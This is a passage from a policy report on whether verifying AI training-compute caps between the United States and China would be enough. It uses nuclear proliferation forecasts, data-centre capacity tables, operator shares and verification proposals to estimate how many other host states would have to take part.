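Forecasts of how many states would get nuclear weapons have a much longer record. In *Predicting Proliferation*, a Brookings Institution study, Yusuf (2009) reviewed American intelligence estimates and expert forecasts since 1945. He found that they mostly predicted too many nuclear states, too soon, and that independent experts exaggerated more than the intelligence agencies did.

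In February 1963, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told President Kennedy that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade. A month later Kennedy publicly suggested there could be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Only China, Israel and India joined the existing four by the end of the 1970s, counting Israel's undeclared arsenal and India's 1974 test. In 1966 the British scholar Leonard Beaton named eight states that could get the bomb between 1975 and 1985 and sixteen more that could follow by 1995. Of those 24, only Pakistan and South Africa built nuclear weapons, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal.

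Yusuf attributes part of the error to forecasters focusing too much on technology and too little on intent. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of technical and industrial capability to identify twelve countries that could produce nuclear weapons within five years. Only France and China had done so by 1965. American security guarantees gave many of the others a reason not to build them. CNAS (2026) judges that the United States and the international community have been relatively successful at preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

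The forecasts were better at identifying which states might build the bomb than at predicting how many would or when. Every state that built it had appeared on the lists, but some built it earlier than forecast. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, an American intelligence report still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

The count of eleven host states resembles those old lists because it includes every state with a plan, as if all of them will succeed. The nuclear record is a good reason to prefer the lower results of three to six. Yusuf also found that outside help was a major factor in long-term proliferation, and most aspiring host states depend just as heavily on foreign chips and capital.

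The analogy is weak in other respects. Most governments had strong reasons not to build a bomb, and from 1970 a treaty committed many of them not to. No treaty forbids large data centres, and they can earn money. A company that wants to serve local customers can take a state past the 10^26 threshold without its government deciding to train a frontier model. The gap between capability and intent misled nuclear forecasters, but it doesn't reduce this count, which measures capacity. The nuclear record therefore gives much less reason to discount the count of 21. Another difference is that a host state can lose its place under a 10% rule just because the largest site has grown, whereas a nuclear state keeps its status when its rivals build more weapons.

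## Testing whether verification between two states would suffice

If the United States and China capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP and checked only each other, their agreement would have gaps from the first day. At least six other states host a site that could complete such a run within 90 days, and American companies probably operate only three of those sites. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would leave only one known gap, in Malaysia, while a cap of 10^24 FLOP would leave gaps in almost every industrialised country.

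### How many pairs of states have to check each other

Two states that check each other form one pair, but if every member of a larger agreement checks every other member, n states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Each pair has to settle what inspectors may see, how they will protect secrets, and what happens if they find something suspicious.

The formula overstates the burden, because small hosts don't need to check one another. Portugal has little reason to inspect a data centre in Armenia if American and Chinese inspectors, who distrust each other, have both been there. If the United States and China check each other and every other member, and the other members check nobody, there are 1 + 2(n − 2) pairs, or 2n − 3. With a single international inspectorate, each state needs only one arrangement.

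| Number of states | Pairs if everyone checks everyone | Pairs if only the US and China check others | Arrangements with one inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 45 | 17 | 10 |
| 24 | 276 | 45 | 24 |

Scher and colleagues propose something close to a system in which only the two leading states check others. Their draft agreement starts with an executive council of two members, the United States and China, and supports independent checking by both. Other states would join the agreement but not necessarily the council, because a smaller council can change the rules faster. A small host might reasonably object, since it would have to admit inspectors from both powers and could send none of its own.

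Adding a small host state to a verification agreement also requires much more negotiation than inspection. The United States has about 29 million H100e to account for, while Portugal's largest known site has 32,000.

### How quickly the outside capacity could finish a run

Suppose that 18% of a world stock of 20 million H100e, roughly the stock at the end of 2025, is outside the United States and China. That is 3.6 million H100e. If someone could use all of it for one training run at 40% of peak speed, it would perform:

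3.6 × 10^6 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 2.85 × 10^21 FLOP per second

A run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 35,000 seconds, or just under ten hours. The stock has roughly doubled since then, which would cut the time to about five hours.

In practice, nobody could pool these chips, because they belong to many companies in dozens of countries, serve paying customers and often lack fast connections between them. The steps of a training run also have to happen in order, so beyond a certain point extra chips barely shorten the run. Harack and colleagues assume, as a deliberate worst case, that developers will be able to train across many sites with very little loss of efficiency, but even then all the owners would have to cooperate.

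A single site is a more realistic case. A site with 100,000 H100e, less than 3% of the 3.6 million, performs about 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second at 40% of peak and would finish the same run in just under 15 days. A single company can run a site of this size with its own chips. At a site of any other size, the run would take 1.46 million days divided by the number of H100e.

Harack and colleagues imagine a system that perfectly verifies 80% of a state's hardware, and ask how much the other side should worry about the remaining 20%. They give no general answer because it depends on the agreement's political purpose. If the agreement caps individual training runs, the answer also depends on how the unverified chips are grouped. An isolated group of 100 H100e would need 40 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. The two governments could ignore thousands of such groups if the owners had no way to link them,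 but they could not ignore a single site with 100,000 H100e.

Governments might also pool part of their capacity. *Programmable Sovereignty*, a paper from the Portulans Institute, recommends pooled computing capacity for states that cannot afford the full independence of the two leaders. The pool is meant as a fallback if a foreign supplier cuts them off, not as a way to break a cap. But a joint site with 1% of the 3.6 million H100e, or 36,000, could complete the run in about 41 days.

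### Who operates the data centres outside the United States

The broadest evidence on operators is the review of 775 data centre projects by Richardson and colleagues. In 2024 the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign computing projects, such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They used the answers only to find sources, which they checked by hand. Where Perplexity found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases.

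They found existing and planned projects worth a total of $360 billion in 123 countries. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided its cloud services, but not if it only supplied money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of value in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host state (excluding China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
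| From another foreign state | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than one in five projects, but these tended to be the expensive ones. Their share of the value could be from 48% to 84%, depending on who operates the projects in the last row. If those projects resemble the rest, their share is about 75%.

Other limits are harder to quantify. The value of many projects was unknown, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing in different countries. The researchers also asked about sovereign projects, so they may have missed ordinary commercial sites, which are perhaps more likely to have an American operator. Some of the projects are in China, which a two-state agreement would already cover, although Chinese projects are underreported. Richardson and colleagues published the review in July 2026, but its data end in the third quarter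 of 2024, before the 5-gigawatt Abu Dhabi campus was announced.

The largest known sites in the six other host states provide a small but more recent check.

| State | H100e at its largest known site | Days to complete 10^26 FLOP | American operator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 282,000 | 5 | No (DayOne); chip owner unknown |
| United Kingdom | 124,000 | 12 | Yes (Google) |
| Indonesia | 84,000 | 17 | Likely (Oracle) |
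| Norway | 51,000 | 29 | Yes (CoreWeave) |
| Australia | 46,500 | 31 | No (Firmus) |
| Portugal | 32,000 | 46 | No (Nscale) |

American companies operate about 42% of this capacity, which is fairly close to 48%. With only six sites, the agreement could be a coincidence, and the result depends mostly on Malaysia.

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim some legal authority over 76% of the world's computing capacity. They add the 54% on American territory to 48% of the remaining 46%. But the 54% comes from an industry estimate for large data centres in general, not AI chips. If 72% of AI compute is in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere, as estimated, the same calculation gives an American share of about 81%. Adding China's 10% brings the two governments' combined reach to 91%. The other 9% of today's stock is about 3.7 million H100e, more than 200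 times what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs.

### Territory, operators and chip suppliers

Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu treat ownership of the data centres as one of three levels of compute sovereignty, alongside territory and chip supply. They studied nine leading cloud providers with about 70% of the world market.

The results differ greatly depending on whether countries are compared by where data centres are, who runs them or whose chips they use. According to ITPro, the providers had 132 cloud regions with AI chips, of which 26 were in the United States, 22 in China and 84 elsewhere. Those 84 are almost two-thirds of the regions, though they probably hold far less than two-thirds of the capacity. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by their own companies, though a few more countries may qualify because the study leaves out smaller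 local providers. Most of the chips were Nvidia's.

CNAS finds a similar dependence among government-backed projects. More than three-fifths of the projects in its index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all the projects have a known American partner. Nvidia supplies chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China avoiding American technology entirely in the near term.

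Dependence on American partners may be starting to fall. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August 2026, and such projects made up about half of those added since January. Some may have undisclosed partners, and a project without a foreign operator can still run on Nvidia chips.

### Whether American authority could close the gaps

Washington could extend a two-state agreement by giving orders to American operators abroad or attaching conditions to chip sales. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records of how customers use their chips, check AI companies' claims and enforce rules. This would work for chips already installed, which ordinary export controls cannot recall. For new chips, an export licence could require the buyer to accept inspections. The November 2026 rule on renting to Chinese companies shows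 that Washington is already willing to restrict how foreign data centres use American chips.

The two governments would have even more influence together. American and Chinese companies design nearly all AI chips, so a host that refused to cooperate would struggle to expand if neither country would supply it. But cutting off supplies wouldn't affect its existing chips, and a site with 100,000 H100e could complete a run in 15 days without new ones.

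Controlling the supply would also take more than two states. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) propose tracking every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. They consider this feasible because so few companies make the parts. These include TSMC in Taiwan, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and ASML in the Netherlands, the only maker of EUV lithography machines. Inspectors would need access to at least some of their factories, so governments that host few AI chips might still have to take part.

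Host states have their own legal powers, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that laws aimed at infrastructure abroad are hard to enforce and that other states may contest them. If the US government ordered Google to stop a customer's job in Britain and the British government ordered it to continue, Google would have to break one country's law. Harack and colleagues point out that a host can limit which people and equipment enter a site, and can seize the site by force. They argue any verification scheme has to allow for this possibility.

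Some governments are already trying to reduce foreign control. According to Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying*, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act sets four tiers of sovereignty requirements and aims to restrict non-EU providers from running cloud infrastructure for sensitive work. The more Washington uses American operators to enforce an agreement, the stronger the case for such laws. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) similarly warned that if the United States acted alone in making its cloud companies identify their largest customers, privacy-conscious customers might move to countries with looser rules. It recommended working with other governments from the start.

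Beijing would also object, because an American company barred from a large training run at home could try it at a site in Britain or Norway, and China would have only Washington's word that this wasn't happening. Chinese inspectors would need to visit the site, which requires the host country's consent.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a precedent for getting that consent without making the host a full party. Only the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated it, but it covered American missiles in Western Europe, and the countries that hosted them agreed separately to admit Soviet inspectors. Hosts might be more reluctant with data centres, because inspectors could learn the secrets of local businesses and governments.

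Better technology could make inspections less intrusive. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) explains how the United States and China could check each other without revealing secrets. Both sides inspect a program that tests for compliance, run it on the private data, and see only the result. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated a version of this. Harack warns that current hardware protections may not withstand an attack by a great power, and suggests running the most sensitive tests in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. Harack and colleagues think a neutral country could be one of the best places for such a data centre. Even an agreement between two states might therefore need a third to host the checks.

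American authority could therefore do a lot in friendly countries, but mostly with the host's agreement. It would be weak in a country that wanted to keep its capacity outside the cap.

### What verification proposals assume about other states

The main technical proposals don't settle how many states must take part. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) use the same Prover and Verifier roles as Harack and colleagues. They allow the Verifier to be a government body or a third party, but leave open which organisation should do the checking. Their methods cover projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, though they suggest a limit of hundreds of thousands of chips might be more practical. Of the six known outside sites, only those in Malaysia and Britain have more than 100,000 H100e.

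Baker and colleagues require the Verifier to establish that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large scattered collection of chips, that could be used to break the rules. This is hard for two states to do alone, because most of the methods Baker and colleagues describe need the cooperation of whoever controls the chips. In a third state that has agreed to nothing, the United States and China would have to rely mainly on intelligence and whistleblowers.

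In Harack and colleagues' version, the Verifier can be several states acting together, so their methods would work with two states or with many.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, don't assume any particular number of parties. They sort ten methods by whose consent each one needs:

- **No consent from the suspected state:** satellite and other remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
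- **Consent from the suspected state:** inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- **Agreement from major chip manufacturers:** chips that report their location, and chips that report forbidden uses.

The United States and China could use the five methods in the first group against any country without negotiating with it, but Wasil and colleagues list ways to evade each method. For instance, an operator could put the site underground or buy the chips through shell companies.

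### Whether other hosts have to join

The hardware firm Amodo argues that verification technology could let both countries slow automated AI development without having to trust each other, which supports starting with two states. This is plausible because the two countries have 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, according to CNAS. The argument is strongest for a short pause. If the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up, as Scher and colleagues estimate, a six-month pause might work without anyone else taking part.

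Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades and argue that it must cover every country. Their rules would reach much smaller operators than a cap on frontier training would, because nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored building. At 40% of peak, 16 H100e would take two and a half years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the draft's absolute limit, but only nine days to reach 10^22, the level at which a run requires approval. Sixteen H100s cost half a million dollars, so nearly every state has buyers who could afford them.

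The coalition would offer reluctant governments security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions if that failed. Nobody has tested whether the two powers have enough influence for this to work. Their influence would also depend on the two continuing to agree, and a host could try to play one off against the other.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that an agreement needs control wherever someone has enough capacity to violate it. As the computing needed for a dangerous model falls, more people can violate the agreement. They expect finding hidden chips to become impossible sooner than the other two main tasks, tracking new chips and monitoring known sites.

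Their estimate of what satellites can find is useful here because satellites don't need the host's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100e uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. In the test they cite, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The sample was very small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

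Satellites can probably find a site with the 16,000 H100e needed to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, unless someone is hiding it. They probably can't find one with the 1,600 H100e needed to perform 10^25 FLOP in the same time. Koopmanschap and Barten think an operator that took active steps could conceal a site of 10,000 H100e or, with difficulty, one of 100,000. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest but leave around a million unaccounted for.

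If the chips needed for a violation become that easy to hide, the number of host states matters less. An undetected group of 1,000 H100e is as much of a problem in Texas or Inner Mongolia as in a third state, although inspectors could follow up a suspicion in the first two places. For now, large runs still need sites that are hard to hide, so it is still useful to know which states have them.

### A test for when two states stop being enough

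Bilateral verification stops being enough when an operator outside the agreement meets all of these conditions:

- **Capacity:** it has enough chips for the prohibited run, at one site or at sites with good connections.
- **Control:** neither Washington nor Beijing can check what the chips are doing and stop them, whether through the operator, the supplier or the host government.
- **Time:** it could finish the run before the two governments noticed and stopped it.

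Nobody knows how long the two governments would take to respond. They could see a large site long before it opened, but learning that it had started a forbidden run would probably require an informant or a spy. They would then have to persuade the host to act. If this took 90 days, any site with more than about 16,000 H100e could finish 10^26 FLOP first. If it took 30 days, the threshold would be about 49,000 H100e, and Australia and Portugal would no longer meet the time condition. Regular access to a site would shorten the response considerably, which is a good reason to negotiate that access in advance.

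The result today depends mainly on the cap. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which would prohibit runs above a fixed size. Scher and colleagues set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, Al Ramiah and colleagues at 10^25, and Aguirre at 10^27, as do Miotti and colleagues. The table shows how many other states meet the conditions for capacity and time, assuming a 90-day response.

| Cap (FLOP) | H100e needed | Other states with a large enough site | Known sites without an American operator |
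|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 160 | Almost every industrialised state | Too many to list |
| 10^25 | 1,600 | At least 8 | At least 3 |
| 10^26 | 16,000 | At least 6 | Malaysia, Australia, Portugal |
| 10^27 | 160,000 | At least 1 | Malaysia |

At 10^26, an agreement between two states is not enough unless Malaysia, Australia and Portugal cooperate. France, Saudi Arabia, India, Japan and South Korea may also have large enough sites, so three to eight more governments would probably have to take part. If only the United States and China did the checking, there would be seven to seventeen pairs of states, far more manageable than worldwide inspection. Britain, Indonesia and Norway would also have to let the United States instruct the American companies there, and probably let Chinese inspectors in.

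For training runs of 10^27 FLOP, verification covering the two states and Malaysia might be enough. The site at Nusajaya, Malaysia, could complete such a run in about 52 days with the capacity operating in January. The site at Waltham Cross, Britain, would need almost four months.

In 2030, many more states outside a two-state agreement will be able to exceed its fixed caps. On the earlier projections, at least 19 states besides the United States and China will be able to complete a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days, and at least 16 could complete a 10^27 FLOP run. A one-gigawatt site with today's chips would finish the smaller run in about 30 hours and the larger one in 12 days, so a faster response would hardly help. With so many hosts, an international inspectorate would be simpler than separate arrangements with each of the two powers.

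A cap that rose with the power of the largest site would leave fewer gaps. Suppose the two governments set the cap at the largest run that a site with 10% of that power could finish in 90 days. With today's chips and a largest site of 9 gigawatts, the cap would be about 7 × 10^27 FLOP. Nine other states would have a site of at least 0.9 gigawatts if companies finished everything they have announced, and four would if the sites reached half their planned size. If the largest site were 35 gigawatts, the cap would be about 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP, and the Emirates would be the only other state with a site of at least 3.5 gigawatts.

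The Emirates would probably fail the control condition, because their campus depends on American chips and US government approval. Verification between two states might then be enough, if the Emirati government accepted inspections. But such a high cap would permit much larger training runs than any known today, so it could preserve a balance between the leading developers without preventing dangerous models.

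An agreement meant to keep a particular capability from spreading would need to lower its cap over time. If the computing needed for a given capability continued to fall sixfold a year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 would take about 8 × 10^22 in late 2030. Around 13 H100e could train it in 90 days, fewer than the 16 that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored buildings. Small developers may not benefit from all of these gains, and four more years at the same pace is a strong assumption. But Scher and colleagues consider the problem serious enough to propose restricting AI research too. Inspectors would have to verify those restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, since counting chips would not reveal a violation.
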